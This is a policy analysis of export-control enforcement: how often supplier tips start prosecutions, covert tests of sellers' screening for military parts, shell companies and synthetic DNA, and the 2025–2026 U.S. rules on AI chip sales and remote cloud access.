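| BNC | Pulse generators to India | Not stated |
| Elatec | Industrial furnace to China | Not stated |
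| Valtex | Insulation blankets for satellites and missiles to China | Not stated |
| Thomas Butler | Plague bacteria to Tanzania | Other: his own false report to the FBI |
| Erik Kyriacou | Night-vision lenses to Iran | Undercover approach |
| Ebara | Cryogenic pumps to Iran | Not stated |
| Mahmoud Yadegari | Pressure gauges to Iran | Supplier |
| Sihai Cheng | Pressure gauges to Iran | Not stated |
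| Tao Jiang | Photoresist to China | Supplier, after a customs alert |
| Biochemical company | Biochemical products to China | Company disclosure |
| 3D Systems | Technical drawings and metal powder to China | Disclosure by a customer |
| KanRus (charged 2023) | Aircraft electronics to Russia | Not stated |
| Mehdi Khoshghadam (charged 2023) | Cables and connectors to Iran | Not stated |
| Kambiz Attar Kashani | Electronics and software to Iran | Not stated |
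| Cadence | Chip-design software and hardware to China | Not stated |
| Applied Materials | Chip-making equipment to a company on the Entity List | Not stated |
| Super Micro executives (charged 2026) | Servers to China | Not stated |

Some of the known origins are strange. Butler, a professor in Texas, told the FBI that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory, when he had destroyed them. Investigators looking into his report found that he had earlier exported related bacteria without a licence. Kyriacou, a former NBC cameraman, tried to sell stolen lenses over the internet to undercover agents posing as arms brokers.

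In the 3D Systems case, the customer reported the supplier. According to Export Compliance Daily, the customer told Quickparts, then a 3D Systems subsidiary, that Quickparts had broken export rules, and the customer submitted a disclosure to BIS. The resulting investigations ended in penalties of more than $25 million from three departments.

Two of the 20 cases are known to have begun with a supplier's tip, and the origins of 12 are unknown. The share that began this way is therefore at least 10% (2 of 20), and could be as high as 70% (14 of 20) if all 12 unknown cases also began with a supplier's tip.

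There are so few cases that classifying one differently changes the range. If the customs alert counts as the first lead in the Jiang case, the range becomes 5% to 65%. If the Jiang case keeps its original classification but the biochemical company's disclosure counts as a supplier tip, the range becomes 15% to 75%.

### Narrowing the range

Nine of the 12 unknown cases are less likely than the other three to have begun with a supplier's tip, because the accused was the exporter itself or its own executives. Cadence, for example, would hardly have tipped off BIS about customers it was supplying illegally. A company further up the supply chain could have reported one of these exporters, but the summaries contain no sign of this.

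For two of the nine, Elatec and Valtex, a more obvious explanation is that the first lead may have come from the companies' own licence applications. BIS had refused both companies a licence for the goods, so officials knew about the buyer and the product before anything illegal happened. In the KanRus case, the authorities detained a shipment in 2022, but the alleged scheme went back to 2020, and they could have learned of it in some other way.

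This leaves three cases with unknown origins in which an outside buyer deceived an American seller (Cheng, Khoshghadam and Kashani). If supplier tips began all three, they began five of the 20 cases, or 25%. A range of 10% to 25% is more plausible than 10% to 70%, provided that nobody further up the supply chain reported the exporters.

Even the 25% figure may be too high. Ian Stewart guesses that intelligence agencies exposed Cheng. In the Khoshghadam case, the seller's bank rejected a payment because the name on it did not match the company placing the order. The seller told the buyer about the problem, and a collaborator in China then handled the payment. The bank or the seller may also have told the authorities, but the seller went on to fill orders for the scheme, so it does not seem to have been very worried.

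Supplier tips began a larger share of the cases in which there was a deceitful buyer to report. Only eight of the 20 cases fit that description, counting the Khan network, and supplier tips began between two and five of them, or 25% to 63%. This range is more useful than the share of all 20 cases for judging how much investigators gain from alert sellers. But it is less reliable, because eight cases are very few and several are in the table because their origins were already known.

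The 2006 list gives some idea of how much this selection matters. Of its first 24 cases, only the summaries for Butler and Kyriacou indicate how investigators found the offender, and neither mentions a supplier's tip. Such a tip could have begun any number of the other 22 cases, so the official summaries alone are consistent with a supplier share anywhere from zero to 92%.

### What the count leaves out

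Supplier tips probably started some of the cases whose origins are unknown. The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the names of people who submit tips confidential, which a company that sells to the same industry every year may value highly. Prosecutors can still mention a tip without naming the company, as they did with the Rhode Island manufacturer, but they don't have to.

When a case's origin is undisclosed, it could just as easily be an intercepted message as a supplier's tip, because intelligence agencies have at least as much reason as suppliers to keep their role secret. Officials sometimes mention the government's own detective work. For example, they say the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, began with government monitoring.

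Company disclosures have the opposite bias. The Justice Department wants other companies to see that disclosure benefits them, so it has good reason to publicise cases like the biochemical company's. It gains less from announcing that a sales manager phoned an agent about a strange order. Disclosures are therefore probably easier to find in the public record than tips, even if tips are more common.

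The cases that reach court are also not typical. Prosecutors need a person they can arrest or a company with something to lose, and evidence of what the defendant knew. Undercover operations are good at producing that evidence because the target explains his plans to an agent. A supplier's report of an enquiry from a front company may contain only a false name and an e-mail address that stops working the next day. Such a report could still lead to a warning for other sellers or a seized parcel, but it would not appear among the convictions.

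ICE told GAO that its export investigations often lasted two to three years, and the BIS cases on Russia and Belarus will generally take longer. A count of finished cases therefore reflects how suppliers behaved several years ago more than how they behave now. If the red-flag letters and supplier lists that BIS has sent since 2024 have produced more tips, most of the resulting cases are probably still open.

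The largest gap is the sales that companies refuse. Suppose smugglers place 100 orders, and sellers turn away 90 of them without telling anyone. Customs and intelligence agencies discover four of the other ten. All four cases would begin with a government lead, so the share of cases that began with a supplier's tip would be zero. The 90 refusals would not appear in any case file. Smugglers could take some of the refused orders to other sellers, but the refusals would still make their work slower and more expensive.

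### Is industry the first line of defence?

Officials often describe exporters as the first line of defence. In 2007, a speaker from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told exporters that their compliance was "the first and best line of defense" for national security. Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, and Matthew Axelrod, his head of enforcement, later called compliance "the first component of effective enforcement", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

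Both statements are about compliance, which mostly means checking buyers, applying for licences and refusing bad orders. A company can comply perfectly without ever reporting anyone, so a low share of cases from supplier tips would not disprove either statement, and a few good tips do not prove them. Testing them would require knowing how many illicit orders sellers receive and how many they refuse, and prosecution records contain neither number.

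BIS states on its tip form that it relies heavily on businesses, a claim that is easier to test, at least in principle. Officials have also told exporters that many investigations began with exporters' tips and leads. This may be true, since an investigation that ends in a warning letter or a dead end still counts. In major cases, though, suppliers have sometimes provided the first lead and at other times helped after someone else provided it. There is no good public evidence that they began most of the well-known cases.

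Axelrod said that disclosures of potentially serious violations rose by nearly 80% in 2023, and he credited the tougher consequences that BIS had introduced for companies that kept quiet. This suggests that companies report more when silence is risky, but they were disclosing their own violations, so the figure doesn't directly measure tips.

BIS could probably report how often a supplier's tip began a major case without exposing anyone. It could sort its closed cases by the type of first lead and combine several years, so that small numbers did not identify a source. Much of the information may already be in BIS's case-management system, which was originally designed to track leads and investigations, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. But the auditors also reviewed 157 end-use checks and found that staff had left supporting documents out of the system for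 111 of them. If the records of leads are equally incomplete, BIS itself may not know how many of its major cases began with a supplier.

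## How often sellers' screening fails when tested

Investigators have tested sellers of military parts, shell companies and synthetic DNA by posing as suspicious buyers and counting how many sellers agreed to supply them. These tests help show how often sellers turn away smugglers, which court records can't show because a refused order rarely becomes a case. None of the tests used a representative sample of exporters, so their results are only a rough guide to how well export screening works.

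### A front company buys military parts

Between May 2008 and June 2009, undercover GAO investigators approached American manufacturers and distributors of sensitive equipment, using invented names and a front company and asking for delivery inside the United States. Kutz (2009) reported 12 cases to a House subcommittee in *Military And Dual-Use Technology*. The investigators bought the goods in ten cases and borrowed two military radios in another. In the last case, they only asked for the price of an oscilloscope because it cost more than $7,500, but the distributor confirmed that it would have sold them one without any checks.

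The purchases included a triggered spark gap, the kind of switch that Asher Karni sent to Pakistan. It cost $735, and the manufacturer quoted a price for up to 100 more. The investigators also paid $2,766 for an accelerometer suitable for "smart" bombs and $570 for a used engine computer from an F-16 fighter.

The sellers had not broken the law. An American company that sells a controlled item to a buyer in the United States has no duty to check that buyer, though it may be liable if it knows or has reason to know that the buyer plans to export the item illegally. Bart Stupak, the subcommittee's chairman, was surprised that the purchases were "apparently entirely legal", according to Nextgov's *Sensitive military technology easily bought and sent to foreign countries* (2009).

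Some sellers did check, without much success. Several asked for a signed end-use statement, and the investigators signed false ones. One distributor's policy was to ask for military identification, but it forgot or didn't bother. Another asked for it and accepted a fake. The company that sold the F-16 computer searched public records for its fictitious customer but did not find the purchase suspicious. The maker of an inclinometer, a device that measures angles, said it had seen none of the government's red flags, and Kutz agreed. A seller can follow the red-flag guidance correctly and still supply a front company.

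The test doesn't give a failure rate, because Kutz did not report how many sellers refused or ignored the investigators. Twelve successes would be much more alarming out of 12 attempts than out of 200.

These were the kinds of goods smugglers want, but the sellers thought they were making domestic sales, as Chitron's suppliers did. The test therefore showed how buyers can avoid export screening more than how well that screening works. GAO also mailed dummy versions of several items to a country known as a transshipment point, and nobody, including customs, inspected the boxes before they left the United States.

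### Thousands of e-mails to company-formation agents

A smuggler who wants a new front company can buy one from a company-formation agent. International standards require the authorities to be able to find a company's real owner, which in practice depends on agents collecting proof of identity. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how easily a customer could get a company without proving who he was. They sent 7,466 e-mails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries, posing as consultants who wanted to form a company.

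In 48% of replies, the agents did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for no identity documents at all. More than half of the e-mails received no reply. To test whether silence was a polite way of refusing a suspicious customer, the researchers sent the silent firms a harmless enquiry, and the vast majority ignored that too.

The researchers also calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of agents a customer must approach to get one offer of a company without an identity check. If 5% of approaches produce such an offer, the count is 20.

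The experiment's main strength is that the researchers randomly assigned a customer profile to each agent. Some agents got an e-mail from a consultant from a low-risk country, while others got one from a customer whose details suggested corruption or terrorist financing. Any large difference in the replies should therefore come from the customer's profile.

| Customer's profile | Agents approached per offer, international sample | Agents approached per offer, US sample |
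|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 11.5 | 9 |
| Corruption risk | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Terrorism risk | 18.5 | 17.4 |

The agents barely distinguished between an ordinary consultant and one who looked corrupt. They were more careful about terrorism, but a determined customer would still have needed fewer than 20 e-mails on average to succeed.

A newer round of the experiment, in 2020 and 2021, involved more than 5,400 approaches. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) found in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* that the overall count had fallen from about 11 to 10, and that the share of approaches leading to a request for certified identification had fallen from 9.7% to 5.6%. They call the comparison tentative because the two rounds used different pools of agents, but it shows no visible improvement after a decade of stricter rules on company ownership.

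Agents have an easier job than exporters, since asking every customer for a passport takes less judgement than deciding whether 16 spare gauges make sense. But exporters answer to an enforcement agency, whereas many countries, including the United States at the time of the first round, did not license or regulate agents. Exporters could therefore screen better or worse than agents do. The results are more directly useful for judging lists of banned companies, because a list will soon be out of date if a listed company can get a new and untraceable name by e-mailing about a dozen agents.

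### Orders for dangerous DNA

Companies that make synthetic DNA have a problem much like an exporter's. Nearly all their customers are legitimate researchers, but a few products could help someone make a biological weapon. For *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (2026), Edison, Toner and Esvelt ordered genetic material related to the 1918 influenza virus and the toxin ricin from 38 providers, with law enforcement's knowledge, and 36 of the providers shipped it.

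Only one of the 36 sellers asked for evidence that a third party had authorised the work, and it asked because of the ricin order. It shipped the influenza material without comment. The customer had published nothing in molecular biology and gave the address of an organisation with no laboratory. An exporter would recognise that the product didn't fit the buyer.

The companies could legally sell what they shipped. American guidance advised but did not require them to screen orders and, if they found a worrying sequence, to confirm with the customer's institution that the customer needed it. Several members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members screen voluntarily, later told the researchers that they had detected the sequences and shipped the orders anyway because they were legal. The result of 36 out of 38 is therefore a poor measure of how often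 screening missed a sequence, and a better measure of how often companies detected one and shipped it anyway.

The researchers retested eight American companies outside the consortium several weeks after law enforcement was supposed to have spoken to them. All eight shipped influenza material, and none asked for authorisation or reported the order.

Other tests are less formal or less complete. IFP's policy proposal, *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, reports that IFP staff had a short piece of Ebola virus DNA delivered to a shared office without answering any questions. This single order shows only that screening can fail. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* sets out a larger test for 2024 and 2025, in which a research consortium uses different kinds of customers and sequences. This could help distinguish companies that check only the product from those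 that check only the buyer.

Of the three trades, DNA synthesis most resembles exporting, because the seller makes a physical product and can ask what the customer wants it for. Some of the orders also crossed borders. Most of the foreign providers were in Australia Group countries, which coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials. Edison and colleagues suggest that these providers may have shipped because it was unclear whether the controls applied to their products.

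But an American exporter that notices a red flag has to resolve it or stop the sale, while these companies had only voluntary guidance. Exporters should therefore do better, though the test can't show by how much.

### Why most alarms are false

Covert tests measure how many bad orders sellers let through. A seller could reduce that number to zero by treating every customer as a suspect, so the number of innocent customers a check would flag also matters.

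In an invented example, sellers receive 1,000,000 orders, of which 100 are illicit. Their screening flags 80% of the illicit orders and only 1% of the innocent ones, which would be impressive compared with the tests above. That produces 80 illicit and 9,999 innocent flagged orders, so under 1% of the 10,079 flagged orders are illicit.

The next step is to question the flagged customers. Suppose the sellers look for independent evidence, such as whether the buyer's factory exists and has machines that use the product. This clears 95% of the innocent customers, but it also clears a quarter of the smugglers. That leaves 60 illicit orders and about 500 innocent ones still flagged, so roughly one in nine of the remaining flagged orders is illicit.

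If the sellers ask only for a signed promise not to misuse the goods, smugglers will sign as readily as anyone else. The promise therefore clears 95% of both groups, leaving 4 illicit orders and about 500 innocent ones still flagged. The sellers have much less work left, but the share of flagged orders that are illicit is the same as before they asked.

| Stage (invented figures) | Illicit orders | Innocent orders | Share that are illicit |
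|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by screening | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| Still suspicious after independent checks | 60 | 500 | 11% |
| Still suspicious after a signed promise only | 4 | 500 | 0.8% |

An inquiry therefore helps only if an honest buyer is more likely to pass it than a dishonest one. The end-use statements in the GAO test did not meet this condition, though such a statement can later be evidence that a buyer lied.

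Independent checks on the flagged orders would take about 5,000 hours if each took half an hour, and they would let through 20 illicit orders that sellers would have stopped by refusing every flagged order. But refusing every flagged order would mean losing 9,999 innocent sales to stop 80 illicit ones.

Screening works far better when sellers know which orders are more likely to be illicit. If all 100 illicit orders are for one type of pressure gauge, and customers place 10,000 orders for that gauge, the same screening produces 80 true alarms and 99 false ones. Nearly half of the alarms are now correct, although the screening's error rates haven't changed. This is the best argument for the government's private warnings about particular products and buyers, because sellers can learn from them where illicit orders are more common.

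### What sellers gain by not asking

In the invented example, a sales manager who approves every flagged order will be right more than 99% of the time. After a few hundred false alarms, the manager may reasonably conclude that the flags are a waste of time.

Sales commissions can make this worse. A salesperson on a 5% commission earns $5,000 from a $100,000 order and nothing for refusing it, while any fine usually falls on the company. The covert tests did not measure the effect of commissions, but the radio distributor in GAO's test did offer to pay them. It lent the undercover investigator the radios after asking only for a driver's licence, then offered him a job selling them on commission.

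Competition is easier to document. DNA companies repeatedly told Edison and colleagues that they would lose customers to less careful firms if they delayed legal orders to verify them. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, published in The Scientist, one provider asked for national standards and "real consequences" for companies that ignore them. The complaint is plausible, though established companies may also like rules that burden smaller rivals. Exporters made the same complaint about catch-all controls in the early 1990s.

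The cost of checks is a weaker excuse, at least for DNA. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite a British analysis that put the security benefit of screening at about £3.50 for every £1 spent, and they note that free screening tools are available. But the company pays the £1 and the public gets most of the £3.50, so a company that considers only its own finances might still not screen. Experts they cite say about 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened.

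France provides some evidence that legal duties can improve screening. In 2024, DNA providers learned that French law covered certain material they had been selling freely. Edison and colleagues report that many more providers serving French researchers then adopted screening tools, though they had earlier turned down free ones. They give no figures, and other things may have changed that year.

The shell-company experiment tested the effects of penalties and bribes. In the American sample, 11.1% of the ordinary e-mails led to an offer of a company without an identity check. When the e-mail mentioned enforcement by the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, this fell to 7.6%. Outside the American sample, mentioning penalties linked to FATF, which sets the international standards, had no significant effect. American agents presumably took the tax authority more seriously because it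 had the power to act against them.

When customers offered to pay extra to avoid the rules, agents demanded certified identification in 14.2% of approaches, down from 18.9%. But they were not significantly more likely to skip identification altogether.

### What Cadence paid

Employees at Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company that makes chip-design tools, chose to make a sale rather than resolve a problem with the customer, which was connected to China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT). The Commerce Department had put the university on the Entity List in 2015 for using American components in computers that support nuclear explosive simulation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cadence Design Admits to Illegally Supplying China, Pays Fine* (2025).

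Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary had a customer called CSCC. The Justice Department's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025) reports at least 59 illegal exports up to September 2020, when Cadence dropped CSCC because of its association with the university.

Better software might not have helped much, because some of the staff already knew who the customer was. Employees concealed the university's identity and removed references to the Chinese military, according to *Cadence to Pay Over $140 Million & Plead Guilty*, an article on the compliance news site GRC Report. *DOJ and BIS Flex Enforcement Priorities*, a law firm's analysis by Duffy, Lenzner and colleagues, says that both settlements centre on intentional misconduct by a few employees of the Chinese subsidiary. Such concealment is worse than overlooking a red flag, and the official guidance addresses this kind of problem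 by telling companies to make sure employees' knowledge reaches a responsible senior official.

In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and pay more than $140.6 million. That is about three times the value of the sales, which Bacic (2025) reports as $45.3 million in *American Leader in Semiconductor Design Agrees To Pay $140M*. Cadence also expected three years of probation, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Cadence to plead guilty and pay US$140mil to US for China sales* (2025).

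Whether this would deter another company depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose, for illustration, that a seller makes 30 cents of profit on each dollar of such sales, or about $13.6 million on $45.3 million. A penalty the size of Cadence's would outweigh that profit only if the chance of paying it was above roughly 10%. A cautious company would also count legal fees and damage to its reputation, so the threshold is probably lower.

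The incentives are different for an individual employee. Cadence settled almost five years after it stopped selling to CSCC, and by then a salesperson could have collected a bonus and moved to another company. A firm that wants its sales staff to care about red flags may need to withhold some of their pay until it is sure of the customer, or at least make sure they don't lose their bonus for refusing a bad order.

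### Do failed checks still slow smugglers down?

Defenders of screening can reply that covert tests hold it to too high a standard. A check that a patient smuggler eventually gets past may still scare off less committed buyers, delay the rest and make them pay more. Investigators who pose as buyers can't measure how many people screening scares off, because someone who never places an order doesn't appear in the results.

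The tests give some indication of how much effort screening adds for a buyer. In the international sample, shell-company customers who looked like terrorist financiers had to approach about 60% more agents than ordinary customers did. The differences between places were larger. A customer needed about 25 approaches in tax havens but only eight in developed countries, and agents in several countries that regulate them asked for identification almost every time. Careful sellers can therefore make a banned product noticeably harder to get. But sending another e-mail takes almost no effort, and a customer could contact 25 agents in an afternoon, so the number of approaches is weak evidence that screening delays buyers.

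For exports, the evidence comes mostly from individual cases. In the Roc-Master case, the purchase order for delivery to Tehran was about $310 more per gauge than the one for delivery to Shanghai. Some of this was probably an ordinary middleman's margin, but Iran would not have needed such a roundabout purchase if it could have ordered from the manufacturer. Sihai Cheng also had to find another middleman after MKS's Shanghai subsidiary turned him away, though his group still got its gauges. Neither case shows that a weapons programme lost much time.

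Delay is also more useful if sellers report the buyers they refuse. Suppose that each seller independently has an 80% chance of refusing a smuggler, who keeps trying until somebody agrees. The smuggler will need five attempts on average and will almost certainly succeed eventually. If one refusal in ten leads to a report, the authorities have about a 29% chance of hearing about the smuggler before the first successful purchase. If half of the refusals do, the chance is about 67%. The refusal and reporting rates are invented, and real smugglers would look for careless sellers instead of choosing at random. They would have less choice for goods with only a few makers, such as the pressure gauges used in enrichment plants.

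## Screening by chip sellers and cloud providers

Advanced AI chips are another product with only a few makers. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful ones to China since October 2022. A Chinese company has two main ways to get around the rules: it can have somebody else buy the chips and send them on, or it can rent computing power over the internet from chips in a data centre abroad. A chip seller has some chance of noticing the first scheme, but the second is mostly visible to the cloud provider that rents out the chips, also called an infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) provider.

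### Checks on the buyer

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) gave sellers of these chips 11 new red flags and seven checks to carry out, mainly on new customers. The table lists the main warning signs and ways a dishonest buyer might get past each check.

| What the seller checks | Warning sign | How a dishonest buyer might pass |
|---|---|---|
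| Date of incorporation | The company started after October 2022 | Buy an older company that has stopped trading |
| Ownership | A parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or an owner the buyer won't name | Put the shares in somebody else's name |
| Address | A home, a virtual office, a freight forwarder, or a location shared with a listed company | Rent an ordinary office |
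| Online presence | No real website, or an English version that differs suspiciously from the others | Pay for a better website |
| Data centre | It cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the servers | Rent space in a real data centre |
| Cloud customers | The buyer cannot confirm that none of its users has its headquarters in China | Give a false assurance |

Two of the red flags are so broad that nearly every buyer will fit one. The first covers any customer that received no advanced chips before October 2022, and the second covers any that received some but whose imports rose significantly afterwards. Most of the world's AI data centres have been built since then, so a seller that investigated all these customers equally would spend most of its time on honest ones.

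The last row of the table is unusual because it concerns the cloud company's customers, whom the seller never deals with. A genuine cloud company may still rent its chips to a Chinese weapons laboratory. BIS therefore suggests that the seller get a written statement from the cloud company that it is not giving anyone access to train AI models for companies from the embargoed countries. A refusal to sign may itself be a red flag.

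Under the guidance, the catch-all controls covered such training only if the seller knew that the resulting model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The same test applied when a cloud company changed what it used its existing chips for, and when Americans supported the training. Until November 2026, a seller could therefore learn that a data centre had Chinese customers and still not need a licence under these controls.

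### Why electricity is harder to fake than a purpose

A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips can draw about 10 kilowatts. Suppose a company in Malaysia orders 500 of these servers and says it will use them to design medicines. The seller can't easily disprove this, since the same servers could train a military model just as well. But the seller can work out that 500 servers need about 5 megawatts, plus more for cooling. If the intended data centre has only 2 megawatts to spare, it can run at most 200 of them. Either the buyer is planning an expansion, or the other 300 servers are going somewhere else.

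A buyer can invent a purpose in one sentence, but to add 3 megawatts of capacity it would need transformers, cables and cooling equipment, which take months or years to install. The landlord, the electricity company and the building contractors would all have records of them, and a visitor could look at the equipment. An honest buyer is therefore much more likely than a dishonest one to pass a check of this capacity, but not much more likely to sign a promise.

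The red flag in the guidance depends only on whether the data centre can "affirm" that it has the infrastructure, which a dishonest operator could do falsely. The claim is much more reliable if someone verifies it, and BIS recommends that suppliers visit the site or use independent auditors.

Even if a thorough visit shows that a data centre has enough power, the operator can still take delivery of the servers and then send them on to China, so the seller may need to go back later. An operator could also show the same 5 megawatts of spare capacity to three sellers, none of whom would know about the others' orders. Small shipments are even harder to check, because an ordinary office building can supply 10 kilowatts.

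Governments are better placed to make some of these comparisons. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If a data centre had imported enough servers to use 5 megawatts but was using only 1 megawatt, officials would have good reason to ask where the other servers were.

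A seller cannot learn who is using the chips from a data centre's power capacity. BIS treats a large power supply as a reason for more scrutiny, because the operator of a data centre of 10 megawatts or more can rent out enough computing power to train large AI models. Ten megawatts can run roughly 8,000 H100s if the whole supply goes to the servers.

### What a cloud provider can see

A chip seller may have no contact with a buyer after delivery, but a cloud provider deals with its customer for as long as the customer uses the service. The provider measures usage for billing, so it knows how many chips the customer rents and for how long. It also knows which account pays and where the customer appears to log in from. If a small online shop suddenly rents 800 chips and runs them day and night for six weeks, the provider can see that this does not fit the business.

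A cloud provider that sees suspicious activity can also switch off the customer's access within minutes, whereas a chip seller that becomes suspicious a month after delivery cannot get its chips back.

A cloud provider doesn't normally read its customers' data, and it can't tell from how busy the chips are whether a model is for hospitals or missiles. The customer may also be a reseller, in which case the provider can monitor all use of the chips without knowing who the user is. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Seeks Comment On Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024) notes that foreign resellers of American cloud services generally do not keep track of who their customers are.

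The company that rents out the chips does not always own the building that houses them. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, is a tenant in other companies' data centres, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026). A landlord can confirm how much electricity a tenant has, but may know nothing about the tenant's customers. A chip seller may therefore have to question both companies.

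### Early proposals to identify cloud customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposes that the US government require cloud providers to verify their largest customers, much as banks do. The requirement would apply only above a certain amount of computing power, which the government would adjust over time to cover the most advanced AI development but not ordinary customers. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers to the government.

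Egan and Heim argued that this would be more precise than restricting chip sales. A government can decide only once whether to let a chip leave the country, but it can limit how much computing power a cloud customer gets and suspend access at any time. They also recognised that the United States would need other countries to adopt similar rules, since customers could otherwise move to foreign providers.

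CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended against restricting American companies' cloud services to Chinese customers in its comments on the October 2023 chip rule. It thought that few Chinese companies were trying to access restricted chips through American providers. It was more worried about access through Chinese cloud companies' own data centres abroad, but believed the October rule had already dealt with that.

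In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud providers to identify the "beneficial owner" of every account and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* defines a beneficial owner as a person who exercises substantial control over the customer or holds at least 25% of it. If five people each owned 20% of a company, none would count as a beneficial owner based on their shares alone.

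Providers would also have to tell the department about any foreign customer's transaction that could result in a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks, according to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule* (2024). This duty would depend on what the customer was doing, whether or not the provider suspected anything, but it would be difficult to judge what a model might be capable of before it was trained.

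The department took comments until April 2024 but does not appear to have issued a final rule. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI, which was the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks are based on a separate order that Trump signed in 2021, which the revocation did not affect.

Even a final rule would not have covered a company like Megaspeed, which is based in Singapore and bought its own chips, unless the company also resold American cloud services. BIS instead began to attach conditions to chip exports. A January 2026 rule on exports to China, published in the Federal Register, requires the recipient to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

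### The November 2026 rule

BIS had long held that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider was not sending the customer any hardware, software or technology that could require a license. It took this position in January 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein.

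Chinese companies could therefore apparently rent chips they could not lawfully buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as companies built data centres there to serve China. CSET had mainly worried about Chinese cloud companies, but companies from other countries could meet the same demand.

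BIS (2026) responded with an interim final rule, which is one that takes effect before the agency considers public comments. It came into force on November 19, 2026, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027.

#### The threshold

The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if the exporter knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a certain amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country. The 22 embargoed countries include China, Russia and Iran. The rule also counts companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, such as a Chinese group's German subsidiary.

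The limit is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). To calculate a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so 758 chips are just over the limit. The National Law Review gives the same rating and does the calculation for several other products.

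| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |

The 758 H100s would fit in 95 servers and use a little under 1 megawatt before cooling, about a tenth of the size at which the 2025 guidance recommended extra scrutiny.

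This rule depends on how much computing power the covered companies can use, regardless of the data centre's size. Suppose a data centre in Spain has 5,000 H100s and rents 500 to a Chinese company and 300 to the German subsidiary of another Chinese company. Together, the two customers can use 800 chips, or about 12.7 million TPP. An American server maker that knew this would need a licence to send the data centre even one more server with advanced chips. If the two customers rented 750 chips between them, the server maker would not need a licence under this rule.

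TPP measures speed, so it doesn't account for how long a customer uses the chips. Someone who rents 750 H100s for a year does far more computing than someone who rents 800 for a day, but only the second customer is over the limit. A customer might also rent 700 chips from each of five unconnected providers, staying under the limit at each one. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centres" that share work as a single system, but the five providers would not obviously be linked, and each would see only its own rentals.

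#### When the seller counts as knowing

The seller needs a licence only if it has knowledge, which means the same here as elsewhere in the EAR, but the seller has to find out more here. It must get information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether companies or people in the covered places directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers. These checks are wider than the licence requirement, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. According to the preamble, BIS wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

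If the Spanish data centre says that it rents 800 chips to Chinese companies, the seller has knowledge and needs a licence. If it shows that it has checked its customers and none is Chinese, the seller can keep the records and go ahead, provided there are no other red flags. If it says that its customer list is confidential, BIS treats the answer as a red flag that gives the seller presumptive knowledge. The seller must then resolve the red flag in some other way, apply for a licence or drop the sale.

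This is stricter than the general guidance, under which an exporter who ignores a red flag only risks being treated as having known. It should make self-blinding much less attractive, because a seller no longer benefits from leaving the awkward question unanswered. But an operator who supplies a complete but false customer list will pass more easily than an honest one whose contracts forbid naming customers. As with end-use statements, the check works only if someone verifies at least part of the answer.

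The seller may also have to look beyond the data centre's direct customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that an acceptable customer might be using the chips to train or provide AI models for a company in an embargoed country. The server maker would then have to know about its customer's customer's customer, which has little reason to answer questions from a company it doesn't deal with.

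#### What cloud providers must do

Data centre operators have their own duties, even if they had no part in importing the chips. An operator that starts with permitted customers and later takes on enough Chinese ones to pass the limit needs a licence for the change. Only the cloud provider can see this change happen, which is its main advantage in screening. Sellers that ship chips without a licence have to warn buyers about this requirement, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

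Operators that were already over the limit have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a licence if they want to continue. Data centres that provide computing power only for systems that recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS.

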